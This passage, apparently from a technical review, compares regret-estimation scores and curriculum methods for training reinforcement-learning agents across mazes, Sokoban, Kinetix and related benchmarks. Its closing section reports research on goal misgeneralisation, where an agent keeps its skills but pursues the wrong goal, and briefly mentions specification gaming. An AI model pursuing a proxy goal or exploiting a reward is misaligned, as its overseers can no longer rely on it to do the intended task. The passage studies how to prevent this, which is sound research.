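| DEGen | MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 |

DEGen with MNA was the only learned generator that did clearly better than random levels. It still reached 0.80 in the key test mazes when the training mazes grew from 13 by 13 to 21 by 21 cells. MNA also improved PLR and ACCEL in both kinds of 13-by-13 maze. But DEGen took about 26 hours per run in plain mazes, compared with 11 for random levels and 7 for PLR. The methods were matched on the number of student updates rather than on computing time.

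### Why PAIRED avoided the key

To open the door, an agent has to walk over the key, face the door and choose a special action. It gets no reward until it reaches the goal.

A maze that requires a key has high regret for a student that has never used one. But the antagonist has trained on the same mazes and has not learned to use a key either. Both agents fail, so the estimated regret, which is the gap between their returns, is zero, and the generator gets no reward for building such mazes. It therefore builds other mazes, and neither agent gets the practice it needs to learn to use a key.

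Dennis and colleagues assumed in their proof that the generator and antagonist coordinate, but that coordination is missing here. The generator gains nothing by adding a locked door until the antagonist can open it, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to use the key until a maze requires it. They could create a large gap between the antagonist's and the student's returns if both changed together, but neither benefits from changing first. Each of the three networks can therefore be doing as well as it can given the other two, while the student never learns the skill.

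The generator fails because the gap does not register skills that both agents lack. The generator is not exploiting an inflated score, since the gap correctly shows that the antagonist does no better than the student. MNA depends less on a second agent's skill, but under its rule for unsolved levels, a maze that requires the key still cannot score above zero until the student has opened the door by luck at least once.

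### Score, diversity or credit assignment

When both generators were trained with MNA as the score, the one that built the whole maze before the student started reached 0.34 in plain mazes, while DEGen reached 0.96. Mead and colleagues attribute the difference to the first generator's less varied levels and its difficulty in working out which placements earned the reward. Even when the student started at a random position, that generator still did worse than random levels.

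DEGen built mazes and divided the reward in the same way whether the score was PVL, MaxMC or MNA, but only MNA beat random levels. Low diversity or hard credit assignment in the method itself therefore cannot explain the difference. The score could still have affected diversity indirectly, for instance by rewarding one narrow kind of maze.

This is the best evidence that training a generator to maximise PVL or MaxMC makes it build poor training levels. It does not show that the generator exploits errors in the scores, because misranking alone could produce the same result. In the key mazes, PLR with PVL also did far worse than random levels, even though it had no learned generator. Mead and colleagues did not report the exact regret of the mazes that the PVL and MaxMC generators built, so the size of the scores' errors on those mazes is unknown.

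MNA was not the better score for every generator. A generator that builds its mazes in advance reached only 0.34 with MNA. PAIRED uses the same kind of generator, but in plain mazes it did about as well as random levels, which reached 0.76. One possible reason is that the antagonist's gap cannot rise much above the true regret, whereas MNA can whenever the critic is too optimistic.

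## Tests in which the ranking of the scores changes

PVL and MaxMC did worse than learnability in JaxNav, and worse than MNA when a learned generator built the mazes. Neither result holds everywhere. Mead and colleagues ran the same replay methods in three domains, and the ranking of the scores changed from one domain to the next.

### The same methods in three domains

The three domains are the plain mazes, the mazes with a key and a locked door, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the student pushes boxes onto marked storage squares and gets a reward only when every box is in place. The Sokoban training puzzles were 9 by 9 squares, and the 20 hand-designed test puzzles were up to 13 by 13. The table shows average success on the test levels over eight training runs, with standard errors of at most 0.05.

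| Method | Plain mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| SFL (learnability) | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| PLR with PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR with MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

In plain mazes, the choice of score made only a moderate difference, and PLR with MNA led SFL by an amount within the margin of error. In key mazes, PLR with PVL or MaxMC did much worse than no curriculum. In Sokoban, SFL solved almost nothing, and ACCEL with MNA, which was near the top in both kinds of maze, solved less than half as much as ACCEL with MaxMC.

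### Rare hard levels in the key mazes

Mead and colleagues attribute the key-maze results to the rarity of mazes that require the key. The student soon solves most mazes but nearly always fails these, and its critic cannot distinguish the two kinds at the start of an episode.

The simplified model from the earlier sections shows what each score does in this situation. The success rates below are invented. The critic's output stays at 0.9, and PVL, MaxMC and MNA are averages after five attempts.

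| Maze | Success rate | PVL | MaxMC | Learnability | MNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No key needed | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Key needed, student has hardly ever used one | 0.02 | 0.002 | −0.80 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Key needed, student has had some practice | 0.30 | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.21 | 0.48 |

PVL and MaxMC rank the ordinary maze highest at both stages. Learnability ranks key mazes above it only after the student has begun to solve them, while MNA does so from the start. With more attempts, MaxMC approaches 0.10 on all three mazes, which may be why it did less harm than PVL.

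The model also suggests how replay can do worse than random levels. Domain randomisation presents mazes that need the key at their natural rate, whereas a curriculum that ranks them last filters them out. Students trained on random levels solved six of the eight test mazes in about 45% of attempts, while students trained by PLR with PVL never solved those six. If misranking explains this gap, it was severe. Counting how many of the stored mazes needed the key would test the explanation directly.

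Mead and colleagues call SFL's result poor and give a different reason for it, which is that learnability depends only on whether an episode succeeded, not on what happened during it. But SFL still beat random levels by 0.16, and the delay shown in the table could account for the rest of the shortfall.

Results depend on the curriculum method and the size of the maze as well as the score. With MaxMC, adding ACCEL's edits to replay raised success from 0.29 to 0.72, a larger gain than most changes of score produced. With MNA, ACCEL was slightly ahead of PLR in key mazes of 13 by 13 cells, but PLR led by 0.77 to 0.57 at 17 by 17 and by 0.43 to 0.31 at 21 by 21. At 17 by 17, PLR also roughly matched the learned generator DEGen, which reached 0.78. DEGen was far ahead only in the largest mazes.

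### Mostly impossible levels in Sokoban

A single unreachable box or storage square makes a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable, so most random puzzles are impossible. Mead and colleagues expect many of the solvable ones to be hard. They therefore suggest that MaxMC suits such a domain better than MNA, whose preference for hard levels helped in the key mazes but is a disadvantage when the student first needs easy ones. ACCEL can then make easy puzzles harder in small steps, since one of its edits adds or removes a box together with its storage square.

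The results only partly support the paper's statement that MaxMC beats MNA in both replay methods. PLR averaged 0.36 with either score, so MaxMC was ahead only in ACCEL. DEGen reached 0.49 with MNA, about the same as ACCEL with MaxMC. MNA therefore did badly with ACCEL's random edits, not in Sokoban generally. One possible reason is that editing a puzzle the student rarely solves often produces one it fails on every scoring attempt, and MNA scores such a puzzle zero.

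SFL probably fails for a different reason. Early in training the student solves almost no random puzzles, so nearly all of them have a measured learnability of zero and SFL cannot use the score to choose between them. PLR and ACCEL can keep a puzzle that the student has solved once and train the student on it again, but SFL discards its stored puzzles every 100 updates and has to find such puzzles again.

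Mead and colleagues used the plain-maze settings for every method without retuning them for Sokoban, which may have made this worse. SFL kept the best 1,000 of 25,000 random levels in its store. If fewer than 4% of random puzzles are ones the student sometimes solves, puzzles with a score of zero fill the remaining places. Half of the training levels also came straight from the random generator. A smaller store and a larger share of replayed levels might have raised SFL well above 0.02. The settings may also have hurt ACCEL with MNA, because its 20 edits per level may be too many for a puzzle that one misplaced box can make unsolvable.

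### TRACED and the error in predicting what comes next

PVL, MaxMC, MNA and learnability all use the student's returns or the critic's predictions of them. *TRACED* also uses another kind of information. It keeps ACCEL's cycle of replay and editing but adds two terms to PVL.

The first term comes from an extra network that receives the student's current view and action and predicts the next view. The estimate of regret for an episode becomes:

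Estimated regret = PVL + α·(average prediction error)

In mazes, the error is the absolute difference between the predicted and the actual view, and α is 1.

The paper's justification splits regret into three parts: the error of a value estimate, a gap in immediate reward and a gap in future value. The third part depends on a learned model of how the environment responds to actions, and the paper argues that PVL misses the errors in this model. But the value estimate is subtracted in the first part and added in the other two combined, so if a worse model changes the estimate, the changes cancel and regret stays the same. The student also does not use the model to choose its actions.

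A theorem in the paper states that, with the right α, the extra term reduces the worst-case error of the estimate. The proof shows only that the model's effect on future value is at most proportional to the prediction error. The effect can be zero while the prediction error is large, for example when the network misplaces a wall that doesn't affect the route. Adding the term then makes the estimate worse. The evidence for using prediction error therefore has to come from experiments.

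The second term, co-learnability, is meant to capture how much training on one level helps with others:

Co-learnability of a level trained at step k = average, over the levels replayed at step k + 1, of (previous score − new score)

Suppose the student trains on level A, and at the next step level B's score falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and level C's falls from 0.30 to 0.26. Level A's co-learnability is the average drop, 0.07. The curriculum multiplies this by a weight β, adds it to level A's estimated regret, and ranks levels by the sum. If β = 1 and level A has an estimated regret of 0.35, its total of 0.42 ranks it above a level with an estimated regret of 0.40 and no co-learnability.

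This measures the benefit to other levels, which learnability ignores, but the measurement is crude. The student trains on four levels at a time, and all four get the same credit for any change that follows. The previous score of a replayed level may be many updates old, so the drop in its score also reflects everything the student has learned since. Levels are also often replayed because their last score was high, and an unusually high score tends to fall at the next measurement even if the student has learned nothing.

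*TRACED* reports a test in which the researchers copied the student after a training step and had the copy replay the same levels, giving two successive co-learnability values for each level. The two values had an ordinary correlation of 0.40 and a rank correlation of 0.20, so co-learnability carries over only weakly from one step to the next.

### Results and ablations

The table compares TRACED with other methods on 12 test mazes (success rate, ten runs) and six terrains for a simulated two-legged walker (return out of a maximum of 300, five runs).

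| Method | Mazes, 10,000 updates | Mazes, 20,000 updates | Walker, 10,000 updates | Walker, 20,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.23 | 0.41 | 3 | −2 |
| Robust PLR | 0.45 | 0.65 | 6 | −2 |
| ACCEL | 0.54 | 0.60 | 50 | 63 |
| TRACED | 0.66 | not reported | 90 | not reported |

After equal training, TRACED is clearly ahead in the mazes, where it took only about 6% more computing time than ACCEL. The paper also claims that TRACED beats the other methods with half the updates, but in the mazes it then roughly ties with robust PLR, at 0.66 against 0.65. The researchers stopped TRACED at 10,000 updates because its success rates fluctuated after their peak in a longer run. ACCEL's success rates also fluctuated after their peak in a long run, but the researchers report its results at 20,000 updates.

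In JaxNav with several robots, TRACED did better than robust PLR and about as well as SFL. This suggests that a score built on PVL can match learnability without measuring success rates, though the comparison used three training runs and about a fifth of the updates in the original SFL experiments.

It is harder to say which of the two terms deserves the credit. The paper reports two sets of maze experiments that remove one term at a time:

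| Version | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| TRACED with both terms | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Without prediction error | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Without co-learnability | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Setting a term's weight to zero is the same as removing it, so the two sets should agree, but prediction error looks more important in the first and co-learnability in the second. Averages for the same version differ by up to 0.20 between the sets, which is more than TRACED's lead over ACCEL in the main results. Prediction error does better in the walker experiments, with a return of 78 for that term alone and 62 for co-learnability alone, but the standard errors are between 11 and 18.

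In a more informative test, the researchers raised α, the weight on prediction error, from 1 to 100, so that prediction error far outweighed PVL. Success in the mazes fell to 0.07, compared with 0.23 for random levels after the same number of updates. Prediction error may improve PVL when it has a small weight, but it is a bad measure of regret by itself.

### Whether prediction error rewards randomness

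*TRACED* acknowledges that the prediction error can become noisy when the environment responds to actions at random. Unlike noise, the error caused by this randomness does not average out over more episodes. In the earlier example, a gate opens on half of all attempts. If its two states are coded as 0 and 1, the network's average absolute error on the gate is 0.5 whatever value between 0 and 1 it predicts. The level's score therefore stays high however well the student plays it.

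Something similar can happen in a maze with no random events. The student sees only a small area, so each step can reveal tiles that neither the student nor the network has seen. If a third of the tiles are walls in random places, the best guess for a new tile is open floor, which is wrong a third of the time. In an empty room, that guess is almost never wrong. Prediction error therefore favours cluttered mazes, even if the student has nothing left to learn from them. TRACED's training mazes did gain walls faster than ACCEL's.

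The preference for more walls may have been useful here, because mazes with more walls are often harder. It also makes the score exploitable, because the editing step can raise it by adding clutter. The experiments do not test how far this would go in an environment with random events, because the mazes, the walker and JaxNav are all deterministic.

### Changing only the share of solvable levels

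Plain mazes, key mazes and Sokoban differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference changed the ranking. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) varied one of them, the share of solvable levels. Their student follows an instruction, such as going to a ball and then to a red square, in a layout of up to six rooms. When they drew instructions and layouts independently, only 2.7% of the combinations were solvable. The others were often unsolvable because the instruction named an object that was not in the layout. When they limited instructions to objects in the layout, 83.4% were solvable.

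With independent draws, domain randomisation solved almost none of the test problems, while robust PLR and ACCEL, both using MaxMC, solved most of them. The share of solvable problems in the two curricula's stores rose towards 100%. With the limited instructions, domain randomisation caught up and solved about 92% of the hand-designed tests, while the two curricula improved by only 1 to 3%. So most of the benefit of scoring came from rejecting impossible problems, which may also be how PLR helped in JaxNav.

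Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also replaced MaxMC with PVL. Students then did clearly worse under robust PLR, ACCEL and a version of ACCEL that starts from the simplest problems, with both ways of drawing instructions. The researchers add that PVL might need its own tuning. Their choice of λ = 0.9, combined with γ = 0.99, may have hurt it, because episodes lasted up to 512 steps with a single reward at the end. Fifty steps before the goal, that reward has a weight of about 0.3% in PVL, compared with 6% under the settings of the 2021 maze experiments. MaxMC does not use λ, so λ does not shrink the reward in its formula.

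Even so, the advantage of MaxMC over PVL is the most consistent result in these comparisons. In the three domains of Mead and colleagues, MaxMC did better than PVL in five of six pairings and tied with it in the sixth. All of these tasks give one reward at the end, which is the case MaxMC was designed for. The result is therefore only weak evidence of how the two scores compare in racing or walking, where rewards arrive throughout an episode.

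### Which properties of a domain matter

How much a bias towards success harms training depends on the share of levels that are solvable. A score that rises with the student's returns removes most of the useless levels when almost every random level is impossible. But if most levels are solvable, the same bias sends the student back to levels it has nearly mastered, as in JaxNav.

The ranking also depends on how difficulty is distributed among the solvable levels. In the key mazes, a small group of levels requires a skill that the rest do not, and only a score that favors rare failures selects them early. In Sokoban, difficulty can grow one box at a time, so ACCEL can start from puzzles the student solves and make them harder. These differences may reconcile two seemingly contradictory complaints about regret-based curricula. Mead and colleagues argue that the standard scores select levels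 that are too easy, while *PACE* argues that PAIRED, by maximizing regret, selects levels beyond the student's current ability. Which error does more damage depends on whether easy or hard levels are scarce.

Learnability also requires the student's results to vary between attempts, but a beginner's results in Sokoban hardly vary. Craftax, where Monette and colleagues' generalised learnability performed well, has many separate rewards, so even a weak student's returns vary between attempts.

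Finally, the ranking depends on the test levels. Every test maze in the key domain requires the key, but few of the training mazes do. A student that never learned to use the key could still solve most random key mazes, so the gap between PVL and MNA would probably have been much smaller on a test set generated the same way as the training levels.

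## Levels that keep a high score after learning has stopped

A level's score should fall as the student gets better at it. If the score stays high after the student has stopped improving, the curriculum keeps choosing a level from which the student learns nothing more. This can happen even with exact regret, if the student lacks information that the best policy for the level uses. It can also happen because the student has become worse at learning, in which case a student that still learned well could make progress on the same levels.

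### Two mazes that look the same

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* uses T-shaped mazes to illustrate the problem of missing information. The student walks up a corridor and must turn left or right at the end. One turn leads to the goal and earns a reward of 1, and the other ends the episode with a reward of −1. The student cannot see the goal, so a maze with the goal on the left looks the same as one with the goal on the right.

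The best policy for each particular maze always makes the correct turn and earns 1. If the student turns left with probability q, its results are as follows (ignoring discounting):

| Position of the goal | Student's expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2q − 1 | 2(1 − q) |
| Right | 1 − 2q | 2q |

The two regrets always add up to 2, so the student can lower one only by raising the other. The smallest worst-case regret is 1, which the student reaches by turning at random.

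The generator can also choose ordinary mazes, where the student's reward is at most 0.9 for reaching the goal and zero for failing. Regret in these mazes cannot exceed 0.9, even if the student never finds the goal. A generator that maximises regret therefore ends up choosing each T-maze half the time and never choosing an ordinary maze. The student may perform very badly in ordinary mazes and still have the best attainable worst-case regret. The researchers call this regret stagnation.

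The regret that remains in the T-mazes is called irreducible. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a formula that splits a policy's average regret over a mix of levels into its shortfall from the best single policy for the whole mix and the irreducible regret. In an equal mix of the two T-mazes, every policy has an average return of 0, while the best policy for each maze earns 1 in that maze. The shortfall is therefore always 0 and the irreducible regret is 1. Neither maze has irreducible regret on its own, because a student trained only on the left-hand maze, for example, would soon learn to turn left.

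The size of the rewards affects how soon learning stops. If the T-mazes gave rewards of 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −1, their irreducible regret would be 0.5. The generator would then choose ordinary mazes until their regret had also fallen to 0.5. If the reward for solving an ordinary maze is 0.9, that happens when the student solves about 44% of them, and little would drive the student to improve further.

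True regret is zero in the coin-flip level, where learnability is misleading, but in the T-mazes true regret is misleading too, and the measures usually used in its place do not correct the problem. In the simplified model from earlier sections, when a student turns at random in a T-maze and its critic correctly predicts 0, PVL is 0.5, compared with at most 0.225 in an ordinary maze. MaxMC is 1 after the first success, and learnability is at its maximum of 0.25.

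### Refining the objective

Minimax regret treats all policies with the same worst-case regret as equally good, including those that fail in every ordinary maze. The researchers propose a stricter objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, which solves a series of games:

1. Solve the ordinary regret game, which yields a policy and the set of levels that the generator draws.
2. Remove these levels, and fix the student's behaviour in every situation that it can encounter while playing them.
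3. Solve the game again for the remaining levels, letting the student change its behaviour only in other situations.
4. Repeat until the generator has drawn every level.

In the example, the first game leaves the student turning at random in the T-mazes. The second game contains only ordinary mazes, so the student has to learn to solve them.

The researchers prove that these steps never increase the worst-case regret. Regret on the removed levels stays the same because the student's behaviour there is fixed. On the remaining levels, the student can always keep its old policy, so the solution of the new game cannot have a higher worst-case regret than that policy. But if one of the remaining mazes starts with a corridor that looks just like a T-maze, the fixed behaviour still makes the student turn at random there, even if another choice would be better for the remaining levels.

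Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this procedure with several stores of levels. In the mazes, it runs robust PLR on the first store for 1,000 iterations and then starts a new one. Before adding a level to the new store, the program repeats the student's actions in levels from the earlier stores and compares what the student would see there with what it sees in the new level. It rejects the new level if the whole episode looks the same as in an earlier level. If only the beginning looks the same, it keeps the level but trains the student only on the part that differs.

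The comparison is simple in deterministic environments, but with random events it would require something like a learned estimate of which levels could have produced an episode. ReMiDi also uses a single network throughout, so training on a later store can change behaviour that is assumed fixed in the theory. The algorithm does not return to earlier stores to repair that behaviour.

### Experiments with exact regret

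The researchers used exact regret as the score wherever they could compute it, so estimation errors cannot explain those results. They first tested a game with six one-step levels and two actions. When every level had its own observation, ordinary regret training reached zero regret on all of them. When the levels shared observations in pairs, one pair had an irreducible regret of 1, while the worst-case regret on the other two pairs could be as low as 0.175. With ordinary regret training, the generator soon drew only the first pair, and the student did not reach the lowest possible regret on the other two. With ReMiDi, the student reached the lowest possible regret on all three pairs.

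In the maze experiment, half of the random levels were T-mazes. Robust PLR trained its students almost entirely on these, and they did poorly on ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi's students did better. In another version, half of the random levels blanked out the student's view. Robust PLR again concentrated on the levels with irreducible regret and did worse than ReMiDi, but its students still learned enough from almost entirely blind training to solve many of the test mazes.

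A game with 64 levers shows most clearly that the guarantee does not ensure useful behaviour. Only one lever is correct, and on half of the random levels the student can see which one it is. On these levels it earns 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. On the other half the answer is hidden, and the rewards are 10 and −10. A student that guesses has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, whereas regret cannot exceed 2 when it is visible. Robust PLR therefore trained almost exclusively on levels with hidden answers. Its students guessed correctly about once in 64 attempts, which is the best possible rate, but they also failed when the answer was visible. ReMiDi's students guessed equally well and always chose correctly when they could see the answer.

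The last experiment used four simulated robots that had to walk forward despite disturbances to their movements. In other levels, the robots had to guess an arbitrary hidden action for a very large reward or penalty. The researchers did not have exact regret values, so they used the return of a policy trained without disturbances as the best achievable return. The table shows average returns over ten training runs for walking without disturbances.

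| Robot | Robust PLR with regret | Robust PLR favouring low returns | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

These experiments show that the failure is possible but not that it is common, because the researchers designed them to contain a great deal of irreducible regret. They note that such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that current estimates of regret are inaccurate, so irreducible regret matters less. This is consistent with the results of Monette and colleagues, who found that exact regret produced the most robust students in standard mazes. However, the second reason also implies that a more accurate estimate could make stagnation worse in environments where levels look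 alike but need different behaviour.

### High scores and poor results in Kinetix

Missing information is an unlikely cause of stagnation in Kinetix, a space of physics tasks introduced by Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024). Each level is a two-dimensional scene made of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The student controls the motors and thrusters and has to make a green shape touch a blue one, which earns a reward of 1. If the green shape touches a red one, the student loses 1 and the episode ends. The student also gets a smaller reward for bringing the green and blue shapes closer together.

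The student normally receives the position, speed and other properties of every object, and the physics is deterministic. Matthews and colleagues point out that one policy could therefore, in theory, be optimal on every level. Their levels come in three sizes, with at most one joint in Small levels, two in Medium and six in Large. Their random generator discards levels that are solved without any action from the student, but it cannot detect impossible ones, which seem to become more common as levels grow.

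*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* trained students with PLR on each size for two billion steps, with five runs per size. The students learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy on each batch of experience.

Performance was worst in Large, where several signs of trouble in the student were also most severe. The network's weights grew most there, and its internal representations became less varied late in training. The rank correlation between the critic's predictions and the returns, which equals 1 when higher predictions always go with higher returns, also fell most in Large and to a lesser extent in Medium.

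Average learnability was highest in Small, but PVL stayed high in Medium and especially in Large, even though learnability and the solve rate were both low there. The researchers compare this with regret stagnation but do not claim to have found irreducible regret. They suggest instead that the student may have lost some of its ability to benefit from levels that the curriculum still ranked highly.

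It is less certain that PVL determined which levels PLR replayed. The text of the paper describes PVL as the score PLR used, but the listed settings give MaxMC. If the settings are correct, PVL was only a measurement, and a high PVL did not cause PLR to replay anything. Even if PVL was the score, an error that raised it equally for all levels would not have changed PLR's choices, because PLR uses only the order of the scores. The published curves show averages for each size, so they cannot show whether the wrong levels within Large ranked highest.

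A student may still have something to learn on a level with low learnability. Suppose the student hits a red shape in half of its attempts at a level and runs out of time in the rest. Ignoring the small reward for distance, an accurate critic predicts −0.5. Each attempt that runs out of time then scores 0.5 above the prediction, so PVL averages 0.25 even though the student never succeeds and learnability is 0. If the student could learn to avoid the red shape, the high PVL would be justified. The critic's predictions became more negative as levels grew, which would be consistent with frequent failures of this kind, but the researchers do not report how often they occurred.

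### Weight clipping and categorical value prediction

To test whether the student's condition was limiting its progress, the researchers tried several changes to its training but kept the PLR rule and the number of environment steps the same. They selected two of these changes for the main experiments.

The first, weight clipping, comes from *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (Elsayed, Lan and colleagues, 2024), which links many learning failures to weights that grow so large that training can hardly change them. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 5 by only 0.2%. Weight clipping sets a limit c and, after every update, resets any weight above c to c and any weight below −c to −c. In the Kinetix study, the researchers applied this to the critic. In Small, they got similar results with scaling factors of 2 and 4 for the range, but much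 worse results with 8.

The second change replaces the critic's single predicted number with a set of probabilities. The method, HL-Gauss, comes from *Stop Regressing* (2024) and works as follows:

1. Divide the range of possible values into bins. The Kinetix experiments used 51.
2. Let the critic assign a probability to each bin.
3. Turn the target value into a narrow bell curve centred on it, and assign each bin its share of the curve.
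4. Train the critic to match these shares.
5. Use the average of the bin values, weighted by the critic's probabilities, as the prediction.

For example, if three bins at 0, 0.5 and 1 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the prediction is 0.65. An ordinary critic learns by minimising the squared error, so an error ten times as large pushes its output ten times as hard. With HL-Gauss, the push on each of the critic's outputs stays between −1 and 1, so a few very wrong predictions disrupt the network less. HL-Gauss outperformed training on the squared error in about three quarters of the 60 Atari video games tested.

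With both changes, students in Kinetix achieved higher solve rates and returns at all three sizes. The critic's ordering of outcomes stayed much more accurate, and PVL fell at every size. The levels that PLR replayed had about as many shapes as before and a similar or larger number of joints, so the curriculum had not just moved to simpler scenes. In Large, weight clipping alone raised returns about as much as both changes together, while HL-Gauss alone helped only modestly.

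When the researchers extended training in Small from two to five billion steps, the return of ordinary students declined, while that of the modified students kept rising. In Kinetix, then, modifying the student recovered at least part of the lost performance with the same rule for selecting levels. This is the clearest difference from the T-mazes, where no improvement to the student can lower the average regret.

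### What this adds to the case against the critic

Rutherford and colleagues suspected the critic but did not measure its errors. The Kinetix study measures them and shows that a critic can get worse during training, so a score may work well early on and become unreliable later. The study also changed how the critic learned, which changed the scores even though the formula for computing them stayed the same.

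The evidence does not fully establish that a better critic produces better scores, or that better scores produce a better student. PVL can fall either because the critic has become more accurate or because the student has mastered more levels. In the simplified model with an accurate critic, raising the success rate from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers PVL from 0.25 to 0.09. The researchers did not measure true regret or how well PVL ranked individual levels before and after the change. Plotting score against success rate for both kinds of student, as in the JaxNav study, would have tested this directly.

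Evidence also suggests that much of the benefit did not come through the scores. The same two changes improved students trained with domain randomisation and SFL, neither of which uses the critic to choose levels. The critic helps to train the policy in all of these methods, so a better critic can improve learning even when it does not affect which levels are chosen. To isolate the effect on the curriculum, one could train two identical students and, for one of them, use a more accurate critic only to score the levels.

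The learnability of the levels in PLR's curriculum did not change consistently either, staying about the same in Small, rising in Medium and falling late in training in Large. If better scores were the main reason for the improvement, one might expect PLR to have found more learnable levels at every size. The growing weights, less varied representations and the critic's decline were associated with the poor performance, but the researchers do not claim that any one of them caused it. They tested only PPO in Kinetix.

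Still, the results make curricula harder to compare. Matthews and colleagues found that PLR and ACCEL, both using MaxMC, did not significantly outperform domain randomisation on hand-designed Medium and Large levels. This may be partly because the student could not make use of the levels it received, and not just because the levels were poorly chosen.

### A million parallel environments

*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for why students stop improving. PPO repeatedly collects a batch of experience with the current policy and updates the policy several times on that batch. Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of which changes would help, so if the policy moves too far on each one, it follows the noise and jumps around a good solution without getting closer to it.

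They tested this explanation without an adaptive curriculum, on 512 simulated robots with different bodies. After a student had reached a plateau, they strengthened the penalty for moving away from earlier policies, and the student immediately began to improve again. When they weakened the penalty for a student that was doing well, its performance fell to the lower plateau. The plateau therefore did not result from permanent damage to the network.

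Running more copies of the environment in parallel reduces the noise by providing more data for each batch, and makes the policy change less for a given amount of experience. Beukman and colleagues applied this to Kinetix, using SFL to choose the levels and running each setting three times. With the usual 2,048 parallel environments, students stopped improving before ten billion steps and then began to get worse. With just over a million environments on 128 graphics processors, they kept improving for up to a trillion steps.

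The largest run also searched through more random levels and stored more of them, so Beukman and colleagues tried those changes separately with 8,192 environments. The students still reached a plateau, which shows that the gain did not come from a better supply of levels. With the same number of environments, a lower learning rate or a stronger penalty for changing the policy helped, but the lower learning rate made training too slow to be practical.

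In the PLR experiments in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, going from 2,048 to 4,096 environments brought little further improvement, which seems to conflict with the evidence that more environments help. But those runs used Small levels and only two billion steps. Beukman and colleagues find that the best size of policy change shrinks as total training increases, so the advantage of many environments may appear only in much longer runs.

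The students that stopped improving with 2,048 environments had trained with SFL, so replacing PVL or MaxMC with learnability is not enough to prevent this kind of stagnation. A level that a student could in principle master keeps the maximum learnability for as long as the student is stuck at a success rate of one half on it.

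## When a wrong regret estimate lets an agent learn the wrong goal

A badly chosen set of levels can slow a student down, and it can also make the student skilled at something other than the intended task. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) provided the first explicit experimental demonstrations of this failure, called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. For example, it might still avoid obstacles but navigate to the wrong place.

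*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives the example of a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. In nearly all training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has learned "go to the corner" earns almost as much as one that has learned "go to the cheese". When the cheese is somewhere else, the first mouse still runs to the corner. The reward was correct throughout training, unlike in specification gaming, where an agent exploits a poorly chosen reward (DeepMind, 2022).

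A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. A curriculum that ranks mazes by regret should therefore select these mazes, and training on them should correct the mouse's goal. When the curriculum uses an estimate instead of true regret, this works only if the estimate is also high on those mazes.

### Average return, worst-case regret and the wrong goal

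The researchers divide levels into two kinds. On an ordinary level, every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one. On a revealing level (they call it "distinguishing"), some policy that is best for the wrong goal falls more than a constant C short of the best possible return on the right goal. Revealing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of the levels the student meets after training. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

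The first theorem is about training for a high average return on a fixed mix of levels. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training ends with some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, at least one such policy π pursues the wrong goal perfectly and satisfies both of these conditions, where V is the average return on the right goal:

V(π; training) ≥ (best V in training) − ε

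V(π; deployment) < (best V in deployment) − βC

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. This policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each revealing level, so its average return in training is at most α below the best. If one training maze in 1,000 is revealing, a mouse that always goes to the corner has an average return within 0.001 of the best, but it may still fail in most mazes once the cheese can be anywhere. The theorem shows only that training could end with such a policy.

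The second theorem is about minimax regret. It assumes that the student can see the whole level and that its worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest attainable. Then, for any mix of levels after training:

V(π; deployment) ≥ (best V in deployment) − ε

Neither α nor β appears in this bound. A student that sees the whole of each level can in principle follow the best policy for it, so the smallest attainable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on every mix of levels. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best on every possible mix has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

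Like the original minimax regret guarantee, this one assumes that the generator always finds the level with the highest regret. If the generator's levels can fall short of that maximum by up to η, the bound on the loss rises from ε to ε + η. As calculated earlier, a score that is wrong by at most e on any level can cause a shortfall of up to 2e, which raises the bound to ε + 2e.

The bound also worsens when the student cannot see the whole level. It grows by the difference between the smallest attainable worst-case regret and the smallest attainable average regret on the levels the student meets after training. In the earlier T-maze example, the smallest worst-case regret is 1 and the smallest average regret on ordinary mazes is 0, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. The experiments avoid this problem by showing the student the full grid.

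### Three environments and two estimates of regret

The experiments use three environments adapted from Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues. Each level is a 13-by-13 grid of tiles, and each free tile has a 25% chance of becoming a wall. An attempt lasts at most 128 steps.

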